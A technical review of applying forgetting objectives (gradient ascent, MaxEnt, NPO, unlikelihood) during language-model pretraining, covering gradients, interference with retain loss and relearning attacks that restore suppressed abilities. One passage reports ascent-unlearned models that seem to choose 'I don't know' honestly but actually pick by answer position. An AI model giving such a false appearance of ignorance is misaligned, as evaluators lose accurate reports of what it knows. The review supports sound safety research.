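# Interference between forgetting objectives and language modelling loss during pretraining

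## What is a forgetting objective, and why apply one during pretraining?

A large language model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict the next token, or piece of text, in a very large corpus. Some of that corpus teaches things developers would rather the model did not know, such as how to build cyberweapons. A forgetting objective is a training loss that discourages the model from predicting text on such topics well, or makes its predictions there uninformative. Researchers have mostly applied forgetting objectives to finished models. Pretraining-time unlearning means applying one during pretraining, alongside ordinary next-token prediction. Researchers still mostly don't know whether a developer can do this without damaging the rest of what the model learns.

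A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often whole words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is -log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. It is 0.69 nats if the model gave that token a probability of 50%, 3.00 if it gave 5%, and zero if it gave 100%. The language modelling loss is the average over many tokens. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8 nats, which is roughly where a freshly initialised model starts.

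Training lowers this number by gradient descent. For each batch of text, it computes the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters would raise the loss fastest, and then moves the parameters a small step the other way. An ordinary model has no separate sets of parameters for chemistry and cookery. Text on both subjects uses grammar, numbers and words like "because", so a step computed from one kind of text also changes the model's predictions on every other kind.

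That sharing mostly helps in ordinary training. With a forgetting objective, however, a step that makes the model worse at the unwanted text can also make it worse at everything else. Interference is a rise in the loss on text where the model should stay good, or a fall in its general ability, caused by the forgetting objective. One cause is gradient conflict, in which the gradients of the two losses have a negative inner product, so a small gradient descent step on one loss raises the other.

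### Unlearning a finished model

Forgetting objectives come from machine unlearning, a field that developed around already trained models. Retraining from scratch is usually impractical, as *PreUnlearn* (2026) notes, so developers try to suppress the unwanted knowledge with further updates while preserving the rest. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal essay that grew out of one such project, attributes the method's appeal to the combination of saving compute and, ideally, producing a model indistinguishable from one that never saw the data.

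The usual method needs two collections of text, a forget set from the domain the model should not master and a retain set covering what it should stay good at. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) gives a simple version of the objective, which adds the ordinary next-token loss on the retain set to the negative of that loss on the forget set, with a weight that controls how strongly the forgetting term acts. Minimising this sum is called gradient difference (GradDiff). A common alternative, maximum entropy (MaxEnt), trains normally on the retain set and pushes predictions on the forget set towards the uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely.

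"Unlearning" is also used for two different goals. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) proposes "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples, as when someone exercises a right to have their personal data deleted. It keeps "unlearning" for removing a behaviour or a body of knowledge, of which the forget set contains only examples. Pretraining-time unlearning has the second goal. Success is harder to check in this case because a model that fails on every document in the forget set may still do well on other documents from the same domain.

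It is also not obvious in advance what else the model will lose. *PreUnlearn* studies how unlearning a forget set X affects other knowledge Y, and traces the damage from the forget set to the rest of its domain and then to distant domains. It finds that existing evaluations are too coarse to show this spread properly. During pretraining, the model has not yet learned most of Y, so the harm may be that it learns some things late or never. A researcher can only see this by comparing the run with a second one that had no forgetting objective.

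### Why suppression afterwards tends not to last

A model that performs badly on forget text may have lost the ability or only stopped showing it. The standard way to find out is a relearning test, which involves fine-tuning the model briefly on forget text and measuring how fast the ability returns. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, run the test at several learning rates and count the most successful attempt, because an attacker would presumably do the same.

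Their oracle matching experiment shows why a model's outputs are weak evidence that it has forgotten something. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean, with Korean as the unwanted ability. They also trained an "oracle", a model of the same design that saw only the English half. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs were almost indistinguishable from the oracle's in both languages. It no longer appeared to know Korean. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean text for 500 steps, the matched model recovered the language much faster than the oracle learned it. They also trained a randomly initialised model to copy the same oracle outputs, and it was about as slow to learn Korean as the oracle. The two copies behaved alike but started from different weights, so the matched model's faster learning must have come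 from what pretraining had left in its weights.

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic according to his profile at MATS, a research training programme, had reached a similar view of factual knowledge in 2024. His post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* covers four datasets, and on three of them a retraining attack recovered facts that unlearning had supposedly removed. On the fourth, made of random pairs of names and birthdays, the attack recovered nothing once the researchers had fixed a bug in the dataset. The models had learned the facts in the first three datasets during pretraining, and the birthdays during later fine-tuning. This fits the suspicion that knowledge from pretraining is especially hard to remove, though one dataset is weak evidence for a general rule.

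If that is right, the obvious remedy is to change pretraining itself, as much recent work does. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, build on earlier findings that removing or rephrasing harmful content during pretraining can make models substantially more robust. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, steer dangerous knowledge into separate modules that a developer can switch off.

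The simplest option is data filtering, which removes the unwanted documents or tokens from the training data. Lee and colleagues consider precise filtering impractical at the required scale, partly because it means labelling the whole corpus, whereas unlearning a finished model took labels for less than 0.01% of theirs. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models spanning two orders of magnitude, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They found filtering effective, robust and inexpensive, and more effective at larger scale. Their evidence bears more directly on whether filtering is practical, at least for a domain as easy to recognise as medicine. It also makes filtering the baseline that more aggressive methods have to improve on. A forgetting objective in pretraining needs labels across the corpus, just as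 filtering does, so it lacks unlearning's advantage of needing few labels. To be worth using instead of filtering, it has to make the ability harder to restore.

### The proposal

The idea of going beyond filtering, as discussed here, comes from a comment thread on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The thread is under a post by Lee and colleagues, dated 13 June 2025, that presents their paper of the same name, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). The post's main claim is that when a fresh model is trained to imitate one that has gone through unlearning, a process called distillation, the new model resists relearning far better than the original does.

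In the thread under *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Roger wondered how much of the method's effect was effectively data filtering, since a model that produces noise on harmful text and behaves normally elsewhere acts much like a filter for a model trained to copy it. But he thought the noise itself might also contribute. In that case, he wrote, distillation would be unnecessary, and using techniques like GradDiff or MaxEnt during pretraining "might be a really powerful technique".

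The GradDiff forgetting objective negates the usual next-token loss on harmful tokens and leaves it unchanged on all other tokens. Filtering, in the same terms, sets the loss on harmful tokens to zero.

Another commenter vaguely recalled that somebody had already found this to "disrupt overall capabilities / make learning harder", but had no reference on hand. The objection is plausible, and working through the arithmetic for a single sentence shows why.

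### One sentence, three treatments

Suppose bread-making is the forbidden subject and the training text contains the sentence "Warm dough rises because yeast makes gas," with "dough" and "yeast" labelled as forget tokens. The probabilities below are invented, each word counts as one token, and the first word is ignored. The last three columns give each token's contribution to the loss, in nats.

| Next token | Label | Probability from the model | Ordinary loss | Zero loss | Active penalty |
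|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dough | forget | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 | -3.00 |
| rises | retain | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| because | retain | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| yeast | forget | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | -0.69 |
| makes | retain | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| gas | retain | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Sum | | | 10.19 | 6.50 | 2.81 |

Under the ordinary loss, the next training step teaches the model about bread by making "yeast" a little more likely after "Warm dough rises because".

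Loss masking sets the loss on a forget token such as "yeast" to zero, so predicting that token has no effect on the parameters. The model still has "yeast" in its context when it predicts the later words "makes" and "gas", and training on those words rewards it for using information from "yeast". A stricter method removes the forget tokens, or the whole document, so that the model never reads them. Rathi and Radford distinguish the two methods. The difference matters for any comparison with an active penalty, because a model trained with loss masking may learn to understand a subject it was never trained to write about.

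The active penalty in the last column is Roger's GradDiff rule. A training step now makes "yeast" less likely in that position. Probabilities must add up to one, so whatever "yeast" loses has to go to other tokens, but the rule doesn't specify which. The penalty also has no lower bound. Reducing the probability of "yeast" from a half to one in a million would lower the total by a further 13.1 nats, while predicting all four retain tokens perfectly would lower it by only 6.50. An optimiser minimising the total can therefore gain more from suppressing one forbidden word than from learning to predict the rest of the sentence, and with shared parameters it may well do the first at the expense of the second. Other forgetting objectives do have a lower bound. MaxEnt's target is the uniform distribution, and the unlikelihood loss, -log(1 - p) for an unwanted token, approaches zero as p does.

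If a coarser label covered the whole sentence, the penalty would also fall on "because" and "makes", which the model needs for almost any subject. Rathi and Radford found that filtering single tokens reduces the unwanted ability as much as filtering documents does, with less damage to harmless abilities. When a filter removes a wrongly labelled "because", the model only misses one chance to learn the word. An active penalty trains the model not to predict it, so labelling errors would probably do more harm.

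### Deliberate and accidental forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is an older, separate problem, despite the similar name. A model that trains on new material often loses old abilities that nobody wanted it to lose. *Learning to Remember* (Feng, 2026) studies how choices made earlier in training can help a model's abilities survive later fine-tuning. Unlearning researchers want nearly the reverse, which is for a model's ignorance to survive later fine-tuning. In both cases, updates for one purpose alter shared parameters that serve another, so interference from a forgetting objective can look a lot like catastrophic forgetting on the retain set. However, this interference comes from a loss that someone chose and can change.

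### How much direct evidence there is

Very little work has tested forgetting objectives during pretraining. The most direct study, *DETER* (November 2026), tests whether suppressing a domain during pretraining makes a model harder to retrain on that domain. It uses biomedical text from PubMed as the domain and considers maximum entropy among its objectives. At every model size, suppression more than doubled the PubMed fine-tuning needed to reach the loss of an unfiltered model, compared with both filtering alone and RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of the text to be forgotten. The drop in performance on retained material was limited.

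That is enough to reject the strongest version of the objection, that any active suppression during pretraining would wreck a model. A weaker version could still be true. *DETER* describes a frontier along which making relearning harder raises general loss, although the tradeoff improves as models grow. It also applies suppression on top of document filtering, interleaved with normal pretraining, whereas Roger's rule leaves the harmful tokens in the text and flips the sign of their loss. A good result for *DETER* therefore does not guarantee one for Roger's rule.

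*DETER* appears to be the only published work that applies GradDiff or MaxEnt from random initialisation and measures the effect on general ability. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate)* (2025) comes close, applying either a masked loss or an unlikelihood loss to high-risk tokens and the ordinary loss to everything else. Most of the remaining evidence comes from methods that share one element with the proposal, such as unlikelihood training, loss or gradient masking, and unlearning in finished models. The evidence from unlearning is the most plentiful but probably the least safe to extrapolate from, because a finished model already has its general abilities and can only lose them, while a model at the start of pretraining has to build them as the forgetting objective changes the same parameters.

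## What does each forgetting loss ask the model to do?

At the start of pretraining, a model gives every token roughly the same tiny probability. A forgetting loss that suits a fully trained model can have a gradient that is much too large at this stage, or close to zero.

### Formulas and gradients

The last layer of a language model produces a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The gradient of a loss on the predictions reaches the rest of the network only through the logits, so the gradient on each logit shows whether the loss pushes that logit up or down, and how strongly. When the gradient is positive, gradient descent lowers the logit.

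The ordinary loss is -log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the true next token. Its gradient with respect to the true token's logit is -(1 - p), and its gradient with respect to any other token's logit is that other token's probability. A training step therefore raises the true token's logit and lowers the others, and these changes shrink as p approaches one.

The table gives the gradient of each forgetting loss at one position in forget text. V is the vocabulary size, p is the probability of the true next token, p_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the same token, and β is a positive constant.

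| Loss | Formula | Gradient on the true token's logit | At random initialisation | Once forgetting has succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | log p | 1 - p | about 1 | about 1 |
| Unlikelihood | -log(1 - p) | p | about 1/V | about 0 |
| MaxEnt | average of -log p_i over all tokens i | p - 1/V | about 0 | 0 |
| Random labels | -log p_s for a randomly drawn token s | p - 1/V on average | about 0 on average | 0 on average |
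| NPO | (2/β) log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β) | W(1 - p), where W = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β) | about 1 if the initial model is the reference | about 0 |

Gradient ascent is the forget half of GradDiff, which Lee and colleagues use with equal weights on the two halves. It flips the sign of the ordinary training gradient. Unlike ordinary training, which slows down as it succeeds, gradient ascent has its smallest gradient when the model is sure of the unwanted token (a size of 0.01 at p = 0.99) and its largest when the model has forgotten it. The loss has no minimum, so gradient ascent never stops pushing the token's probability down. In pretraining, it would also start at full strength, before the model had anything to forget.

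According to *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), this missing lower bound causes models to produce gibberish after gradient ascent, even when a retain term encourages legible text.

*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov et al., 2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss to stop models repeating themselves. Its training method penalised words from the preceding text while raising the probability of the true next word at the same position. A forgetting objective instead penalises the true next token without training the model towards any alternative. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the gradient starts at 0.00002, so the penalty has almost no effect until the model begins to learn the unwanted text. The gradient grows as the model learns that text and shrinks as the model forgets it.

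MaxEnt's gradient also starts near zero, because its target is a uniform distribution over tokens, which is roughly what a model predicts at initialisation. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) chose this target in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* partly because a randomly initialised model knows nothing about the forget set. The gradient would not stay near zero for long in pretraining. One of the first things a model learns is that words like "the" are common, and it will apply this to forget text too, where MaxEnt pushes its predictions back towards uniform.

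MaxEnt has two versions, which measure distance from uniform differently. The one in the table is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. Yuan and colleagues use the divergence in the other direction, which equals log V − H, where H is the entropy of the prediction. Its gradient on a token's logit is p(log p + H). This is zero for a uniform prediction, but it also approaches zero as the model becomes certain of one token, so the entropy version has a smaller gradient on text that the model has memorised. For example, if a model gives one token 99% and spreads the rest evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000, the gradient on that token is about 0.15, compared with 0.99 for the cross-entropy version.

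Training on random labels replaces the true next token with another one and applies the ordinary loss. If the replacement is drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the average gradient is the same as in the cross-entropy version of MaxEnt. The gradient from a single draw is much noisier, because each step pushes the drawn token up at nearly full strength even when the predictions are already uniform. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes variants that train the model to predict more sensible replacements, such as invented facts or "I don't know".

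Negative preference optimisation (NPO) multiplies the ascent gradient by a weight W. W is one when the model gives the text to be forgotten the same probability as the reference model does, and it falls towards zero as the model's probability drops below the reference's. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) derives the same reweighted form. Unlike the ascent loss, NPO's loss never falls below zero.

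### Does the unlikelihood gradient explode?

Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Negative Self-Distillation* that the unlikelihood loss causes gradient explosions on tokens the model is very confident about, but their appendix contradicts this. As the token's probability p approaches one, the loss and its derivative with respect to p, 1/(1 - p), both go to infinity. But the derivative of p with respect to the token's logit is p(1 - p), so the gradient on that logit is p, which cannot exceed one. The gradients on the other logits are also bounded, because they are all negative and add up to -p. The ordinary loss has logit gradients of the same maximum size.

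Part of their concern still holds after the correction, because the gradient is largest where the model is most confident, and those tokens tend to be punctuation and fixed phrases that are needed in all kinds of text. Pei and colleagues replace the loss with 1/(2 - p), whose logit gradient, p(1 - p)/(2 - p)², peaks at one eighth when p is two thirds and returns to zero at p = 1. This suits their goal of improving mathematical reasoning by pushing a model away from its own careless answers. In a forgetting objective, however, the gradient would be close to zero on the text the model had learned best.

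### Where the lost probability goes

Ascent lowers one logit and raises all the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gets the biggest boost. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the result the squeezing effect and shows that it gets worse as the penalised token becomes less likely.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001, and ascent penalises the last one. After one large step on the logits (step size 1), the probabilities are about 0.680, 0.252, 0.068 and 0.0002. The penalised token had very little probability to begin with, so almost all of the first token's gain came from the second and third tokens, which were not meant to be suppressed. *SPS* (2026) describes the same mechanism in reinforcement learning, where it makes a model's outputs less varied.

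*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) attributes this effect to the softmax itself, so a larger or better network would not avoid it. The paper reproduces the effect in a setup with no neural network or language, following earlier work that found it in logistic regression.

At random initialisation, all tokens have roughly equal probability, so gradient ascent on forget text has no favoured token to push probability towards. Once the model has learned from the retain text which words are common, gradient ascent should push probability towards those words.

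*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao et al., 2026) gives a related argument against ascent. It assumes that ascent leaves the ratios between the other tokens' probabilities unchanged, so that a close synonym of the suppressed word inherits most of that word's probability. But ascent shifts those ratios in favour of the likelier tokens. If the synonym is the next most likely token, it gains even more than the paper calculates, which makes the objection to ascent stronger.

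### One context, two kinds of text

Some contexts, such as "The next step is to", occur in both forget and retain text. If the earlier text doesn't distinguish them, the model has to make the same prediction in both cases. The definition of each loss determines its effect on that prediction.

Let q be the share of the occurrences that come from forget text, and w the weight on the forgetting loss. Write p_retain and p_forget for how often each token comes next in the two kinds of text. GradDiff's average loss per occurrence is then the sum over all tokens of

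-[(1 - q) p_retain - w q p_forget] log p

This looks like the ordinary loss with the bracket in place of the token frequencies. If the bracket is positive for every token, the best prediction is proportional to the bracket. If it is negative for even one token, the loss falls without limit as that token's probability goes to zero.

This example uses a vocabulary of three tokens, with q = 0.2, w = 1, p_retain = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and p_forget = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The table gives the best prediction under each loss, with MaxEnt in its cross-entropy version. The third column gives the extra loss on retain text, in nats, compared with a perfect prediction of that text.

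| Treatment of forget text | Best prediction | Extra retain loss | Forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | (0.440, 0.300, 0.260) | 0.011 | 1.20 |
| Loss masking | (0.500, 0.300, 0.200) | 0 | 1.30 |
| Unlikelihood | (0.506, 0.302, 0.192) | 0.0002 | 1.32 |
| GradDiff | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) | 0.047 | 1.61 |
| MaxEnt | (0.467, 0.307, 0.227) | 0.003 | 1.25 |

Masking already gives the ideal prediction for retain text. GradDiff overshoots it, making the third token half as likely as it should be because that token is common in forget text. The damage grows quickly with the weight w, reaching 0.31 nats at w = 1.5, and the loss has no minimum once w exceeds 1.6.

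A real vocabulary makes this worse. If a technical term sometimes follows the context in forget text but never in retain text, the bracketed expression for that term is negative for any positive weight. In this calculation, driving the term's probability to zero does not increase the loss on retain text, because each logit can change independently. In a real network the logits depend on shared parameters, so pushing one logit down indefinitely is likely to disturb others.

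MaxEnt is nearly harmless in the table only because the vocabulary is so small. Its best prediction mixes the retain frequencies with the uniform distribution, and with three tokens the two are quite close. With 50,000 tokens, of which only the same three ever occur in this context, MaxEnt moves a fifth of the probability to tokens that never appear. The extra retain loss rises from 0.003 to 0.22 nats for the cross-entropy version, and is about 0.86 nats for the entropy version at the same weight of 1. GradDiff's stays at 0.047 nats, so MaxEnt now does more harm than GradDiff. Lowering the weight to w = 0.1 reduces the cross-entropy version's extra loss to about 0.025 nats.

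How much this matters depends on how often the model can't tell forget text from retain text. A trained model can usually tell from a long context, so q is close to zero or one in most places. Early in pretraining, the model makes little use of context and treats many positions alike, so q is close to the forget set's share of the corpus. If that share is 5%, MaxEnt with a weight of 1 initially raises the language modelling loss by about 0.05 nats, while GradDiff pushes towards zero the probability of any word more than 19 times as common in forget text as in retain text. The model might recover later, once it can recognise the subject.

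### Knowing the answer or recognising the subject

To put a low probability on exactly the right token, a model has to identify that token. For example, to avoid "yeast" after "Warm dough rises because" and still treat every other word normally, it has to identify "yeast" as the next word. Similarly, a student who scores zero on a true-or-false exam must know the answers, since guessing would get about half of them right. To produce a uniform distribution, the model only has to detect that the text is about bread.

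Ascent can reward the model for learning the information that the loss is meant to prevent it from learning, which is a good argument for using MaxEnt instead. A model that learned the information under ascent might also relearn quickly, if fine-tuning only had to reverse how the model used it.

But the model can also satisfy the ascent objective in an easier way, by recognising the subject and putting nearly all its probability on one irrelevant token. This makes every word about bread unlikely, whether or not it would have come next. Finished models seem to do something like this. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared nine unlearning methods and found that those based on ascent tend to output repeated, abnormal tokens. When the researchers added an "I don't know" option to multiple-choice questions, some of these models picked it often, which looked like honest ignorance.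 The rate dropped towards chance when they shuffled the options, so the models had mostly been choosing the option by its position.

The gradient ascent formula doesn't determine which of the two solutions the model learns in pretraining. The easy solution requires less knowledge, but it concentrates probability on a junk token, and the model could do the same on retain text when it misjudges the subject.

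### How NPO slows the collapse

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave the standard account of what goes wrong with ascent. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers first teach a model about all 200 and then try to make it forget some. Forget quality on TOFU is the p-value of a test comparing the unlearned model with one never trained on those authors, and Zhang and colleagues counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

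Under pure gradient ascent, forget quality improved briefly and then fell, while the model's general performance dropped quickly to zero. This is called catastrophic collapse. In the task of forgetting 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then declined drastically, even with a retain term. Stopping early can avoid the decline, but the right stopping point varied across tasks with no clear pattern.

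*Negative Preference Optimization: From Catastrophic Collapse to Effective Unlearning* attributes the collapse under gradient ascent to its nearly constant gradient, which keeps moving the output by about the same amount at every step even after the model has forgotten an example. The paper proves a version of this for logistic regression on a forget set of nearly orthogonal inputs. The distance the parameters travel grows in proportion to the number of steps under ascent, but only with its logarithm under negative preference optimization (NPO), so NPO also drifts without limit, but far more slowly. The theorem includes neither a retain term nor shared layers, so it explains why collapse is fast but doesn't show how much performance on retain text would suffer in a transformer.

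The experiments are consistent with this. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors in the dataset, NPO with a retain term was the only method to exceed 0.05 in forget quality while largely preserving general performance. Raising the weight on the retain term from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting, but raising it to 5 made forgetting worse. The paper's tentative explanation for the improvement is that the retain term helps the model keep its sentence patterns while it loses the facts.

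NPO is awkward in pretraining because it needs a reference model. The obvious choice is the random initial model, which makes W equal to one at the first step, so NPO starts out identical to ascent. Its weight then falls slowly when NPO is applied token by token. With β = 0.1, a token at a thousandth of its reference probability still gets 67% of the ascent gradient. NPO is normally applied to whole answers, where the token ratios multiply, so if each of 20 tokens falls to a tenth of its reference probability, the weight at the same β is only 0.02. A token-level version would probably need a larger β.

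A developer could use recent checkpoints as references instead, but Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that this would be dangerous. They had a model forget the TOFU authors 1% at a time, using the latest model as the reference for each round. NPO's general performance fell to nearly zero within a few rounds, although it had held up when forgetting 5% or 10% at once. Performance stabilised when they kept the original model as the reference throughout. The formula plausibly explains the collapse, since each new reference resets W to one and restores the full ascent gradient. SimNPO, a variant described in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), needs no reference and normalises by answer length, which makes it the more natural candidate for pretraining.

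In a finished model, MaxEnt did better than ascent or NPO. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget what it knew about 20 real people, using a retain term with each loss. The model's average score on five general benchmarks fell from 56.6% to 36.8% under ascent, 39.1% under NPO and 52.9% under MaxEnt, and it forgot the most under MaxEnt. Ascent with a retain term is GradDiff, so this directly compares the two main candidates for pretraining, GradDiff and MaxEnt. The result is consistent with the shared-context calculation. A finished model can easily recognise a question about a named person, and MaxEnt should interfere little with language modelling in that case.

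### Smoothed ascent

Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, try to stabilise gradient ascent by mixing in safe text. For each forget example, they find or generate K - 1 similar but safe examples, then spread the training weight over all K using a smoothing rate r. The forget example gets a weight of -(1 - (K - 1)r/K) and each safe example gets -r/K. A negative weight means gradient ascent, and a positive weight means ordinary learning. Setting r = 0 gives plain gradient ascent, while a negative r makes the model learn the safe examples and strengthens the ascent on the forget example.

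They also derive an ideal rate, which minimizes the size of the combined update. This rate depends on the angle between the gradients of the forget and safe examples. That angle changes throughout training, so in practice they fix the rate r at the start.

The method's TOFU results are mixed, although the paper says it consistently beats plain ascent. With OPT-2.7B, forget quality rose from 0.05 to 0.40 at r = -4, while general performance fell from 0.485 to 0.475. With Llama-2-7B, no smoothing rate improved forget quality over plain ascent's 0.007, and several made it worse, though general performance rose slightly. The method amounts to GradDiff with a carefully matched retain set, which may reduce damage to neighbouring subjects, but the forget term still has no lower bound.

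### Flattening only part of the prediction

Other recent work keeps the aim of MaxEnt but applies it to less of the text or less of the vocabulary. PALU, a method from Zhai and colleagues, does both. It finds the sensitive phrases in each answer and acts only on the first three tokens of each phrase, on the theory that a model that cannot begin a phrase will not finish it. At those positions, it takes the 5,000 tokens that a frozen reference model considers most likely and pulls their logits z towards a common value c by minimising the average of (z - c)². The gradient on each of these logits is proportional to z - c, so it shrinks as the logit approaches c. The remaining logits receive no direct gradient from this loss.

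The PALU paper argues that flattening the whole vocabulary also suppresses grammatical words that the model needs for fluent text. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B and 5% of the authors to forget, general performance was 0.624 with PALU, 0.511 with an earlier method that flattens everything, and 0.358 with GradDiff. A model that had never seen the authors scored 0.627. With Llama-3.1-8B the gaps were much smaller (0.616, 0.571 and 0.554, in the same order), so some of GradDiff's low score is specific to the older model.

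In ablations, flattening only the single most likely token reduced general performance to about 0.0001, while going from 5,000 tokens to the full vocabulary added almost nothing to forgetting. A strictly uniform target was too strong, and setting c to the average logit worked better. Applying the loss to the first three tokens of each phrase gave better forgetting and general performance than applying it to all tokens or to three random ones.

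Two features would need to change for pretraining. A randomly initialised reference has no meaningful list of likely tokens, so the list would have to come from the current model. Blocking the start of a phrase prevents a finished model from saying it, but the aim in pretraining is to stop the model from learning the content, so the rest of the phrase would need at least loss masking.

*BLADE* (2026) has a version of MaxEnt that looks easier to transfer. Its loss at each token is max(0, τ log V - H), where H is the entropy of the prediction and τ is a fraction between zero and one. The gradient is zero once the entropy reaches a fraction τ of its maximum. The loss needs no reference model, and it would be inactive at random initialisation. A developer could set τ low enough for the model to keep basic word frequencies in forget text, which might remove much of the early conflict between MaxEnt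 and ordinary learning.

### Ordinary words in forbidden text

Zhai and colleagues found that only 25% to 28% of the tokens in an answer from TOFU's forget sets carry the information to forget. The others are mostly words like "the" and "is". Gradient ascent trains the model to make all of them less likely, and unlikelihood loss penalizes the most predictable ones most strongly.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) extracts a list of knowledge tokens from the forget set in advance and maximises entropy only on those tokens. Of the measures it compares, entropy most consistently separates facts that a model has memorised from invented ones, which supports using entropy as the training target for those tokens.

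Pei and colleagues choose the tokens automatically. They run a frozen copy of the model with and without a prompt that encourages careless reasoning, and penalise only the tokens that the prompt makes more likely, by an amount that depends on the size of the increase. Training raised the average score of Qwen3-4B on seven mathematics benchmarks by 7.5 percentage points, so active penalties need not damage a finished model. But the run also included a term that kept the model close to its starting point. Training collapsed at around step 120 without this term, and a model in pretraining has no good starting point to stay close to.

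Their token selection is also far from precise. The researchers sorted tokens into style tokens, which affect the style of an answer, and working tokens, which carry out the mathematics. Even with the filter, the average style token received 2.6 to 3.5 times as much weight as the average working token, depending on the version. The alternatives they tested did worse, with ratios of 3.9 and 5.4. Choosing the right tokens may therefore be as hard as choosing the right loss.

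## How can interference between two training losses be diagnosed?

A run with a forgetting objective can end with a higher retain loss than a run without one because the objective penalises the wrong tokens, the network has too little capacity, or the optimiser takes steps that are too large. Each cause needs a different fix, but the loss curves alone don't show which one is responsible.

### Three sources of interference

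Shared contexts cause interference when the same words can precede either kind of text, as in the earlier three-token example. A larger network or a better optimiser would not help, because the model can make only one prediction from those words.

Shared parameters cause interference when the model could in principle satisfy both losses, but an update that reduces one changes weights needed to keep the other low.

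Unstable optimisation causes interference when the steps are so large or erratic that the retain loss rises regardless of whether the two gradients conflict. Gradient ascent is prone to this because its updates don't shrink as training continues.

| Source | What to measure | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared contexts | Retain loss where the earlier text doesn't reveal the subject, such as the start of a document | A label at the start of each document that gives the subject away |
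| Shared parameters | Inner product of the two gradients, layer by layer | A larger network, or separate parameters |
| Unstable optimisation | Gap between the actual change in retain loss and the change its gradient predicts | Smaller steps |

The label is useful only as a test. If adding it removes most of the damage, the model distinguished the two kinds of text poorly without it.

### What one step does to the retain loss

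Let R be the retain loss and F the forgetting objective, with gradients g_r and g_f. Training minimises R + wF, where w is the weight on forgetting. With learning rate η, plain gradient descent moves the parameters by -η(g_r + w g_f). For a small move, the change in R is the inner product of g_r with that move:

change in R ≈ -η(|g_r|² + w g_r·g_f)

The term |g_r|² is the progress that ordinary training would make. The other term is the effect of the forgetting objective, which is harmful when the inner product is negative.

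The cosine similarity, cos φ = g_r·g_f / (|g_r||g_f|), measures how closely the two gradients agree in direction, from -1 to 1. The weighted ratio of their norms, ρ = w|g_f| / |g_r|, compares their sizes. The change in R is then -η|g_r|²(1 + ρ cos φ), so 1 + ρ cos φ is the fraction of the usual decrease in R that remains when the forgetting objective is added.

The cosine between the two gradients means little without the ratio of their sizes. At a cosine of -0.1, if the gradients are the same size, the retain loss falls 90% as fast as it would without the forgetting gradient. If the forgetting gradient is ten times as large, the retain loss stops falling. At twenty times, it rises as fast as it would otherwise have fallen.

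This calculation assumes that g_r stays the same throughout the step. The next term in the Taylor expansion corrects for that:

change in R ≈ -η(|g_r|² + w g_r·g_f) + (η²/2) uᵀHu

Here u = g_r + w g_f, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. The extra term is positive when the retain loss curves upwards along the step. If the loss has the same curvature h in every direction and ηh is 0.1, a step along g_r alone achieves 95% of the predicted fall. Adding a forgetting gradient that is perpendicular to g_r and five times as large doesn't change the first-order prediction, but it makes |u|² 26 times larger. The curvature term is then 130% of the predicted fall, so the retain loss rises even though the cosine between the gradients is zero. This example is pessimistic, because the loss of a real network tends to curve steeply in only a few directions.

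### The three conditions for harmful conflict

The best-known account of when conflict does damage comes from Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. It introduced PCGrad, a method that removes the conflicting component of each gradient. They write that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own", since the combined gradient still lowers the combined loss. They hypothesise that the damage comes when three conditions coincide:

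- **Conflict:** the cosine between the two gradients is negative.
- **Unequal size:** the similarity 2|g₁||g₂| / (|g₁|² + |g₂|²) is low. It is 1 for gradients of equal size and about 0.2 when one is ten times the other.
- **High curvature:** the combined loss curves steeply upwards along its own gradient, averaged between the current parameters and the next ones.

The larger gradient then dominates the step, and the curvature makes the dominant task improve less than predicted and the other task worsen more. Their theorem combines the first two conditions by requiring the cosine to be less than the negative of the size similarity. By the first-order formula, this is enough for the task with the smaller gradient to get worse.

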